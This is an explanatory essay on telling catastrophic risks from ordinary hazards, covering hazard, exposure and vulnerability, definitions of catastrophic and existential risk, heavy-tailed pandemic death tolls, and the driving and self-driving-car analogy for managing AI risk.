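# Telling catastrophic risks from ordinary hazards when judging powerful technologies

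## What is the difference between a hazard and a risk?

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. Common examples are a pandemic from an engineered virus, a nuclear war and, in the view of many researchers, a loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Authors and lawmakers disagree about how large the harm has to be. Ordinary hazards such as ladders, kitchen knives and household bleach also hurt a great many people each year, but in separate accidents that don't disrupt the rest of society. The difference matters for a powerful new technology because a government that treats every harmful thing as a possible catastrophe will ban much that is useful, while one that mistakes a possible catastrophe for an ordinary hazard may not get a chance to correct the error.

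Bleach, a tiger and a vial of smallpox in a laboratory freezer are all dangerous, so the word is little help in deciding how worried to be about each. Safety specialists use separate terms for whether a thing can do harm, whom the harm could reach, how badly it would hurt them and how likely it is.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) explains this to consumers with the example of a zoo tiger. The tiger is a hazard because it could severely injure a visitor, and it remains one even though its enclosure keeps them apart.

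*Exposure* means the people, systems or assets that a hazard can reach, and how much or how often it reaches them. The cage works by cutting exposure. Leaving a car parked in the driveway also cuts exposure. *Pesticide Hazard vs. Risk*, a fact sheet by the National Pesticide Information Center at Oregon State University, uses the parked car as an analogy for a sealed container of pesticide, which is just as toxic as an open one but much less likely to hurt anybody.

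*Vulnerability* is how badly a hazard hurts those it reaches. A seat belt lowers a driver's vulnerability without changing the car or the road.

*Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity, under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same tiger poses a tiny risk to a zoo visitor at the railing and a large one to a visitor who climbs over it.

*Expected harm* boils a risk down to one number. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

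expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

If a machine has one chance in a hundred of an accident that would kill ten people, and causes no other harm, its expected harm is 0.1 deaths. In many technical fields, "risk" means this number. According to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usage came into risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear power, and some analysts accept no other. It is still worth keeping probability and severity separate, because very different combinations of them can give the same expected harm.

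An example with invented numbers shows how much exposure can matter. Two identical tanks hold the same toxic gas. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a major leak, which would kill one in ten people within a kilometre. One tank is in a desert, with 10 workers in range, and the other is in a city, with 20,000 residents.

- Desert: 0.001 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.001 expected deaths per year
- City: 0.001 × 20,000 × 0.1 = 2 expected deaths per year

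The hazard is the same, but the expected harm differs by a factor of 2,000. Now suppose the city gives its residents alarms and sealed rooms, so that a leak would kill one in a hundred of them. The expected harm drops to 0.2, even though the tank is unchanged. A difference in probability can also change the risk. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter from a book on risk communication, compares a region that gets a severe hurricane once in 200 years with a region that gets one every 20 years. Both face the same hazard, but the first faces a tenth of the risk.

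### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The tank calculation has the same form as an analysis that disaster researchers use for floods, earthquakes and eruptions. A United Nations working group on disaster terminology used this form when it defined disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, where capacity means the resources people have for coping. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, including its lava and hot gas, its size and its frequency. Exposure is the number of people and buildings within reach. Vulnerability depends on things like shelters, evacuation plans and stocks of food and water. Nobody can stop an eruption, so the authorities have to reduce the risk through the other components, for instance by refusing building permits near the crater.

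In *AI-Related Risk* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024), Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati apply this scheme to AI. They start from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They accept this definition but think it gives too little help to someone who has to reduce a risk, because it does not show where the risk comes from. Unlike with volcanoes, a state can sometimes remove a technological hazard itself, as several countries did when they banned asbestos.

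They then asked which component of risk is most concerning for different kinds of AI system. For a program that detects skin cancer, they pointed to the hazard, because a missed tumour can kill even if the program beats human doctors on average. They put systems used in courts and in war in the same group. For the recommender systems that choose videos and advertisements on large platforms, the main concern is exposure. A bad recommendation rarely does anyone much damage, but these systems reach practically every user. For social robots used with older people or autistic children, it is vulnerability, because these users are easier to harm than most, even though the robots' mistakes are mostly social blunders and they work in small, controlled settings.

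This sorting rests on judgement rather than measurement, and it oversimplifies slightly. A cancer patient is vulnerable too, and Zanotti and colleagues themselves note that a recommender system may exploit the weaknesses of the people it reaches. Still, the sorting helps a regulator choose whether to keep a system out of hospitals, limit who may use it, or protect the users who are easiest to hurt, depending on which component of the risk is large.

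General-purpose systems are hard to fit into this scheme because their developers cannot list all their uses in advance, and a hazard must be identified before anyone can reduce it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can misdiagnose an illness, give bad financial advice or help to write malicious software. Zanotti and colleagues therefore recommend limiting exposure by keeping such models out of critical settings and releasing them to few users at first. They acknowledge that some risks may appear only once a great many people use the system. Their example of how fast exposure can grow is ChatGPT, which reached a million users in five days in 2022. OpenAI had built it by adapting an existing model, so exposure grew enormously even though the hazard had changed rather little.

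There is a further difference from volcanoes, which do not pick their victims. A criminal with an AI system can look for the worst-defended target, and then hazard, exposure and vulnerability no longer vary independently. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, has the formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, with the warning that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction. Scoring each component from one to five and multiplying the scores would give a number without a clear meaning. (The tank example could multiply because every quantity in it was a probability or a head count.)

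Authors also differ over whether to add a fourth component, though for most purposes the choice makes little difference. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a version of the formula that divides by the ability to cope, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds "response", and Zanotti and colleagues treat coping as part of vulnerability.

### Two ways to go wrong

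People who confuse hazard with risk can err in either direction. They may assume that a real hazard poses a large risk. BfR observes that consumers tend to see the mere presence of a harmful substance in food as a problem, even where scientists expect no ill effects. Linseed and bitter apricot kernels release small amounts of poisonous hydrogen cyanide when chewed, but people who follow the consumption advice come to no harm. The threshold for calling something a hazard is very low. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* defines an exposure as a hazard unless its risk is zero in all circumstances. Agencies that classify causes of cancer similarly judge whether an exposure can cause cancer, which is separate from estimating how large the risk is.

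In AI, the mistake of treating a hazard as a risk usually starts with a test of what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which leading language models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols in virology. That is good evidence of a serious hazard. To assess the risk, an analyst would also have to estimate how many people want to misuse such help, whether they could obtain the materials and skills, how often the developer's safeguards would stop them, and how far an outbreak would spread. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model and says that many published assessments treat them as the output.

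The opposite error is to conclude that something is not a hazard because its risk has been small so far. If a caged tiger has hurt no one in ten years, that is evidence about the cage rather than the tiger. A hazard needs only some circumstance in which it does harm, and a clean record covers only the circumstances that have occurred, so it can never rule a hazard out. The tiger's record is a reason to expect another safe year if the cage, the keepers and the visitors stay the same, but it gives little reason for confidence if someone plans to take the cage away. Engineers prefer to remove a hazard where they can for a related reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with flammable materials. As long as they are in the building, an unforeseen chain of events can set them alight.

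Safety tests of AI models can also lead to this second error. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Even if testers find nothing alarming, the model may still be capable of much worse behaviour.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that assessments can overstate or understate risk when they leave out attackers and their targets. For example, a model may score very well on a hacking test but add little risk where the real targets have strong defences. Another model with a middling score may add a lot of risk if it lets thousands of unskilled people attempt attacks that used to require an expert.

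### Loose terms in writing about AI

The literature on AI makes these errors easier because it often uses "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the fields that coined the terms keep them apart, as Khlaaf (2023) found in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. In the paper's worked example, the hazard is that a language model produces text with biases that harm some groups more than others. The risk consists of two judgements about that hazard: its severity ("critical", because several people could suffer physical or mental injury) and its likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten). Writing only that "bias is a risk of language models" names the hazard without giving its severity or likelihood.

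"Threat" has the least consistent meaning of the three terms. Khlaaf treats it as a computer security term for an undesirable event that could compromise a system. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it to mean a hazard with intent behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that when AI safety researchers write "threat model" they seem to mean roughly what safety engineers call a hazardous event, an event that can cause harm. They also found no consistent answer in the literature to when a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazardous event, such as whether it has to threaten billions of dollars in damage or a certain number of deaths. One of their own two examples of a hazardous event is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but an ability is not an event, and by their definitions it looks like a hazard.

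International standards contain two definitions of risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The choice matters in practice because a company that buys insurance against lawsuits has dealt with a risk in the first sense without making the people its product might injure any safer. Ziosi and colleagues follow the safety definition for this kind of reason, and so do Touzet and colleagues.

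People use "hazard" and "risk" inconsistently outside AI too. Cioca, Tušar and Langerholc (2023), in *Food Risk Analysis*, compared the English text of five European Union food regulations with the versions in other official languages. The regulations define both words, yet the researchers counted 657 places where translators had rendered "hazard", "risk" or a related term inconsistently. The total is somewhat inflated because it counts older and newer versions of the same laws separately, but native-speaking food experts confirmed 610 of the cases.

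Two risks can have the same expected harm even when the deaths occur in very different patterns. The city tank in the calculation above has an expected harm of two deaths per year, and so does a stretch of river where two swimmers drown every summer. An analyst could describe the hazard, exposure and vulnerability correctly in both cases and get the same figure, even though the tank, on average, kills nobody for centuries and then kills 2,000 people in an afternoon. The United Nations working group draws a similar contrast between frequent, low-severity risk, which it calls "extensive", and rarer, high-severity risk, which it calls "intensive". The National Academies chapter lists deaths that come all at once and effects that cannot be reversed among the features that increase public concern. No definition of hazard or risk settles the largest question, which is whether those features should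 also count for more in a decision, and how large or lasting a loss must be to be called a catastrophe.

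## What makes a risk catastrophic rather than merely serious?

Some researchers define a catastrophe by its death toll. Others ask whether humanity could ever recover, and by that test a war that killed half the people on Earth might not qualify.

### The main definitions

The best-known figures come from Bostrom and Ćirković's essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They use "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is too small to count. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion counts, even if it spares some region entirely. They deliberately left the range in between vague. Others, including Seth Baum in his 2009 review of the book, have treated the upper figure as the threshold anyway.

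By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. Bostrom and Ćirković's examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

Other authors set different thresholds. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, require harm to about 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 flu, which they give as an example, killed between 3% and 6% of the people then alive, so it falls short if only deaths count. Statutes on AI set their own thresholds. These thresholds differ so much that readers learn little from the word "catastrophic" unless the author gives a number.

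The philosopher Nick Bostrom also sorts risks without counting bodies. The grid in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has one axis for scope, meaning how many people a harm affects, and one for severity, meaning how badly it affects them. These are Bostrom's examples:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
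| Local | One more vehicle in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinner ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso | Loss of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |

In an earlier version of the grid, Bostrom and Ćirković counted a risk as globally catastrophic if its scope was global or wider and its severity was "endurable" or worse. The grid plots only scope and severity, so adding probability would require a third axis.

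The grid captures harms that a death toll misses, such as a tyranny that kills few people but ruins the lives of billions. The grid and the death toll can also conflict. Genocide is in the local row, so by the grid it is not a global catastrophe, yet Bostrom and Ćirković include the Nazi genocides in their historical list. The grid also doesn't distinguish deaths that come steadily from deaths that come all at once. Ageing is placed beside a dark age because it kills people in every generation, even though it kills them one at a time and every society has adapted to that.

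Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or could drastically and permanently destroy its potential to develop in a desirable way. Besides extinction, this includes humanity never fully developing its technology, developing it but building an irreparably flawed world, or building a good world and later ruining it. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) has a shorter list: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

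Both definitions include outcomes in which nobody dies early, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. They also exclude some of the deadliest events in history. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but it meets neither definition because Europe recovered.

Disasters are hard to define by the loss of "potential" because the term is ambiguous. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should depend on how things turn out or on the prospects at the time. Suppose a war leaves humanity with a one in ten chance of rebuilding, and it does rebuild. In hindsight the war did not permanently destroy humanity's potential, but an observer the day after would have had good reason to call it an existential catastrophe. Greaves also distinguishes a loss of potential from a loss of expected value. The war arguably left humanity's potential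 intact, since a good future was still possible, but it greatly reduced the expected value of the future.

### Two risks with the same expected harm

A death toll alone is not enough to distinguish a catastrophe from a steady run of accidents. Risk A, a hypothetical hazard, kills 40,000 people a year, with each death independent of the others, and so causes 10 million deaths in 250 years. Risk B kills nobody in most years, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 40 million people in one event. Both risks have the same expected harm of 40,000 deaths a year (for Risk B, 0.001 × 40,000,000).

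The difference is in the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly toll typically strays from its average. For a large number of independent and individually unlikely deaths, it is about the square root of the average:

- Risk A: √40,000 = 200
- Risk B: 40,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1.26 million

Risk A therefore kills between 39,400 and 40,600 people in almost every year, while Risk B's yearly toll is never close to its average. Real accidents are not quite independent, because a hard winter or a recession affects many people at once, so a real toll for Risk A would vary somewhat more.

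Past records are useful for estimating A but nearly useless for B, because no 50-year average of B can come close to the true figure. The chance of no B event in 50 years is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, and the average is then zero deaths a year. In the remaining 5% of cases, the record contains at least one event and the average is 800,000 deaths a year or more, which is at least twenty times too high. It would take about 3,000 years of records to have a 95% chance of including even one event.

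Society can also learn from experience with A. If a new safety rule cuts A's deaths by a tenth, the toll drops by 4,000, or twenty standard deviations, and statisticians can see the effect within a year. A rule that halved the probability of B would prevent five times as many deaths on average, but probably nobody alive today would see any evidence that it had worked.

### Concentrated, shared and irreversible harm

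Forty million deaths in one event do more damage than the same number spread over a thousand years, because hospitals, rescue crews and governments can only handle so much at a time. Spread out, the deaths come to about 110 a day, which a large country can cope with indefinitely. In a single event, patients whom doctors could normally save die because there are no beds, and some of the doctors die too. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) measures past epidemics by deaths per year relative to world population because the rate determines how well health systems cope.

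Two pandemics illustrate the difference. According to figures compiled in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), the third plague pandemic killed about 18.5 million people between 1855 and 1960, or about 175,000 a year. The Spanish flu killed about three times as many people in total between 1918 and 1920.

In a *common-cause failure*, one shared fault causes many failures at once. Engineers install backups on the assumption that the backups will fail separately. If each of three emergency generators has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a million. If they are in the same basement, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding during the emergency, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 1,000. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators.

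Even a weak link between deaths matters when the population is large. Suppose Risk A threatens 400 million people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year. Suppose also that some shared cause links the deaths, so that if a particular person dies, the chance for each of the others that year is 2 in 10,000. The expected toll is still 40,000, but the standard deviation is about 40,000, compared with 200 if the deaths were independent.

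Bostrom and Ćirković point out that a large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot and fine particles and change the climate worldwide. A country whose harvest fails can normally buy grain abroad, but not if harvests elsewhere have failed for the same reason. A cascade of failures has a similar result. Chin, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives the example of a tightly optimised supply chain in which a minor disruption sets off one failure after another.

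*Irreversibility* removes the chance to correct a mistake. Hunters killed off the great auk, a flightless North Atlantic seabird, in the nineteenth century, and no later conservation law could bring it back. A permanent loss can still be small, which is why Bostrom puts the loss of a beetle species in the mildest column of his table. A fatal accident is also irreversible for its victim, but a disaster is irreversible for society when it leaves no survivors, or too little for them to rebuild with. Ordinary safety depends on investigating accidents and changing the rules afterwards, but Grey and Segerie argue that existential risks call for prevention because nobody could learn from the failure.

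### Heavy tails

Risk B has only one size of disaster, but most real hazards produce events of many sizes. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, rare and huge events make up much of the total harm. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum size u, the probability that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (u / x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, events above a given size are twice as common as events above double that size. If α is 2, they are four times as common.

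Such a distribution has a finite mean only if the frequency of events falls faster than their harm grows. Suppose we group the events into bands, each covering events twice as large as the band before. From one band to the next, the harm per event doubles and the frequency falls by a factor of 2^α. If α is above 1, each band adds less to the mean than the one before, and the contributions add up to a finite mean of αu/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the contributions never shrink, and the mean is infinite. The variance depends on the square of the harm, which quadruples from band to band, so the variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less.

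| Exponent | Mean | Variance | Average of past events |
|---|---|---|---|
| α > 2 | Finite | Finite | Settles, though slowly if α is close to 2 |
| 1 < α ≤ 2 | Finite | Infinite | Settles very slowly, and is usually too low until a huge event |
| α ≤ 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Never settles, and tends to grow as the record gets longer |

If α is one half, for instance, doubling the number of recorded events tends to double their average size, because the longer record is likely to include an event much larger than any in the shorter one. An analyst who treats the shorter record's average as the true average will underestimate the danger, perhaps enormously.

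Heavy tails vary considerably. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) estimates an α of about 2.5 for economic losses from extreme events, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 6. Deaths have a heavier tail than economic losses, but their mean is still finite.

### The dispute over pandemics

Pandemics may have a much heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020, each estimated to have killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Three epidemics, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu, account for nearly three quarters of all the deaths. When Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they got an α of about 0.62, low enough for an infinite mean.

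No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so the true mean must be finite. To allow for this, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of deaths so that the world population corresponded to infinity, fitted the tail on that scale, and converted the result back. This gave a "shadow mean" of 20.1 million deaths for the large epidemics, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million. For all epidemics, the shadow mean was 7 million, compared with a recorded mean of 4.9 million.

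They also tested how much bad data could affect their result. In 10,000 altered copies of the list, they changed every death toll by up to 20% in either direction, and in 10,000 more they deleted between one and seven epidemics at random. The mean still appeared to be infinite. They concluded that nobody should compare deaths from pandemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, whose totals have thin tails.

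Marani and colleagues found a similar tail in a larger collection of epidemics from 1600 to 1945, which excluded those that vaccines or treatments had ended. Their exponent for deaths per year relative to population was about 0.71. The agreement is encouraging, though the two lists cover some of the same history.

Álvaro Corral thinks the evidence for a power law is much weaker than it looks. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), Corral reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits them equally well. A log-normal distribution can also have a heavy tail, but its mean and variance are always finite. When Corral generated artificial epidemics from one, he could not distinguish them from the real ones with the usual tests. A true power law should also give roughly the same exponent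 throughout, but the estimate rose from 0.34 to 0.45 as Corral restricted the fit to larger epidemics, and it passed 1 for the very largest.

The historical list also has serious gaps. Between 735 and 1485 it contains only one new epidemic, the Black Death, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb deleted a few entries at random, but that cannot correct for a list that already favours famous disasters. Corral (2024) later called their stretched scale "ad hoc and unphysical" in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, and argued that the real problem is that there are too few data from the extreme tail to tell the models apart.

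The expected death toll depends heavily on the choice of model. Corral calculated the expected total deaths from an epidemic that has already killed more than one million people. The simple average of the 18 such epidemics on record is about 21 million, the log-normal model gives about 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives infinity. Corral still warns that log-normal risks can be enormous, and accepts that a power law is the more cautious assumption. The critique therefore undermines the particular exponent and the infinite mean, but not the practical point that a few events dominate the total and that past averages are a poor guide to it.

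Simulations support the same conclusion. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year. The Center for Global Development, which published the work, explains that a typical year would have far fewer, and that most of the deaths come from severe, infrequent epidemics. Madhav and colleagues put the chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. Pandemics are therefore a real hazard whose pattern resembles Risk B's but is less extreme.

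### Does equal expected harm deserve equal concern?

Someone could accept all this and still argue that Risks A and B deserve the same concern. A person's death is no worse for them if 40 million others die too. A government that counted each death from B as two deaths from A would sometimes choose a policy that leads to more deaths on average, merely to avoid deaths that happen all at once. It would also let people die of A this year to guard against a disaster that will probably not occur for centuries.

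The usual replies deny that the expected harms are equal, rather than disputing the principle. One reply concerns *lost recovery*. The figure of 40 million deaths covers only the event itself, and Bostrom and Ćirković note that in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes from the effects on social order. If famine and disorder afterwards killed as many people again, B's expected harm would be 80,000 deaths a year, twice that of A. This may be too pessimistic for an event of B's size, which would kill about 0.5% of the world's population. The Spanish flu killed a larger share, and it scarcely shows on Bostrom's graph of world population over the last century. The reply is much stronger for a disaster that kills billions.

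*Lost learning* matters even at B's size. Suppose trial and error reduces A's toll by 2% a year. Over a century, A would then kill about 1.7 million people, while B, if its probability stayed the same, would have an expected toll of 4 million. This argument is weaker when people can study the hazard without suffering it. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from old craters and observations of asteroids that pose no threat, but they have no comparable evidence for many other rare disasters.

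The argument from lost future generations applies only to existential risks, so it does not help to separate catastrophic risks from merely serious ones. Bostrom takes it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only extinction also prevents all later generations from existing.

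Bostrom made a rough estimate of this loss. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length could still follow. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives in expectation, or 100 million. This calculation does not settle how much a society should spend on such a reduction.

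The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person exists yet. Many people reject the second assumption. If people who never exist lose nothing, then at today's population Parfit's war that kills everyone is worse than his war that kills 99% by about 80 million deaths, while the 99% war is worse than peace by roughly 8 billion. Bostrom and Ćirković themselves say that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than any other global catastrophe depends "very sensitively" on the weight given to possible future people.

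## What does the comparison with driving show?

Risk A, the invented hazard that kills 40,000 people a year in separate accidents, closely resembles driving in the United States. Driving is also the standard example in a common reply to worries about AI. Cars kill many people, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them, because they are so useful. Society licenses drivers, sets standards for vehicles, requires owners to buy insurance and accepts the deaths that remain. In 1980 the US Supreme Court used driving as an example of a risky activity that few people would call unsafe. The argument is that AI will hurt people too, but if its benefits are large enough, we should accept its dangers and manage them in the same way.

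The argument doesn't assume that AI is harmless, and it recognises that caution can lead to deaths. Kalra (2017) made this point about self-driving cars in testimony to the US Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, arguing that human drivers will go on causing avoidable deaths if society waits until the cars are nearly perfect. Whether the argument works for AI in general depends on which features of driving let society cope with road deaths, and whether AI shares them.

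### Why road deaths are manageable

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to estimate deaths by cause, gives a higher figure of 1.34 million for 2023, as Adhiambo (2026) reported in *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*. In the United States, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that about 36,640 people died in 2025, or 100 a day, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

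That is 1.10 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles. At this rate, one person dies for about every 126 people who drive 12,000 miles a year for 60 years. Potter reported an even lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

Most of these deaths are unrelated. A drunk driver in Ohio doesn't make a crash in Texas more likely, and even a terrible coach crash kills dozens of people, not thousands. The deaths are not perfectly independent, since they rose by 10.8% in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, far more than chance would produce. But between 2014 and 2025 the annual total stayed between about 32,700 and 43,200, a range that hospitals and insurers can plan for.

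Crashes are also frequent enough to study. NHTSA has a census of fatal crashes going back to 1975, so a dangerous design can show up in the figures while there is still time to fix it. This happened even with airbags. The first ones inflated with the same great force in every crash and killed some people, mostly children and small adults sitting close to the dashboard. Regulators let carmakers reduce the force, and gentler designs had reached most cars by 1998. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who advocates driverless cars, tells this story in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.

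But fixes can be very slow to come. In 1966 about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, five times today's rate, and the rate had been rising slowly for several years. Carmakers mostly blamed drivers, but in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) the lawyer Ralph Nader accused manufacturers of leaving out safety features that engineers already knew how to build. General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader, and the resulting scandal helped the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act pass Congress in 1966. The federal government could now set safety standards for new cars, and it soon required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash.

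Nader and the regulators deserve only part of the credit. The death rate had already fallen substantially between the 1920s and the 1950s, before any federal vehicle standards existed, and since 1966 better roads, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine have also helped. But vehicle design clearly mattered. The rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) attributes much of that decline to better vehicles.

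For the comparison with AI, the delay matters more than who deserves the credit. Cars had killed more than a million Americans before Congress acted. The country could act that slowly because the deaths came separately and there was always another year to do better. Even a manageable danger isn't managed automatically. Stobbe (2026) reported in *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* that about 90% of fatal crashes now happen in poorer countries, which have seen little of the improvement.

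Aviation improved faster than driving, but it also took decades. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) notes that commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, and that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly 100-fold. Barak expects AI to be harder to make safe, partly because it is developing so quickly, going from the equivalent of a bicycle to a spaceship in perhaps a decade. There is also no single outcome to track, such as whether a plane landed safely, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

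At aviation's average pace, ten years of learning would cut the death rate by a factor of only 2.5 (100^(10/50)). AI developers might improve faster, since software is easier to change than aircraft, but they can only learn from failures they notice and can still respond to.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Self-driving cars are a form of AI, and everyone agrees on what it looks like when they fail. Even so, it is surprisingly hard to prove in advance that they are safe.

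Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, and its true rate is λ deaths per mile. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

The higher the true rate, the less likely the clean record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so

upper bound on λ ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of this formula with the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet has to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it is at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

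Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, which makes the required test distances much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, before anyone could estimate its death rate to within 20%. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the no-failure test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles. The rare harms that people worry about most therefore take much longer to measure than common ones.

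Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost as far as the 275-million-mile test requires. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are Waymo's own figures:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
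| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar streets in the same cities, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. It includes drunk, tired and teenage drivers. The table therefore compares Waymo with average driving, and a sober, attentive person in a new car would do better than average. The newer car may account for little of that difference, because a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers.

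The figures also leave out freeways, make no adjustment for the time of day and come from cities with hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars only use urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. On those roads, these limits are more likely to change the size of Waymo's advantage than to reverse it.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The 3/n rule, which assumes no deaths, doesn't apply because Slotkin counts two in crashes involving driverless Waymos, though neither was the Waymo's fault. With two deaths, the upper bound is about 6.3/n, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is twice the human rate. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because the human rate spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle on the road. Still, the deaths alone can't rule out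 that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers. The figures on serious injuries make that very unlikely, but they measure a different outcome.

### One driver in thousands of cars

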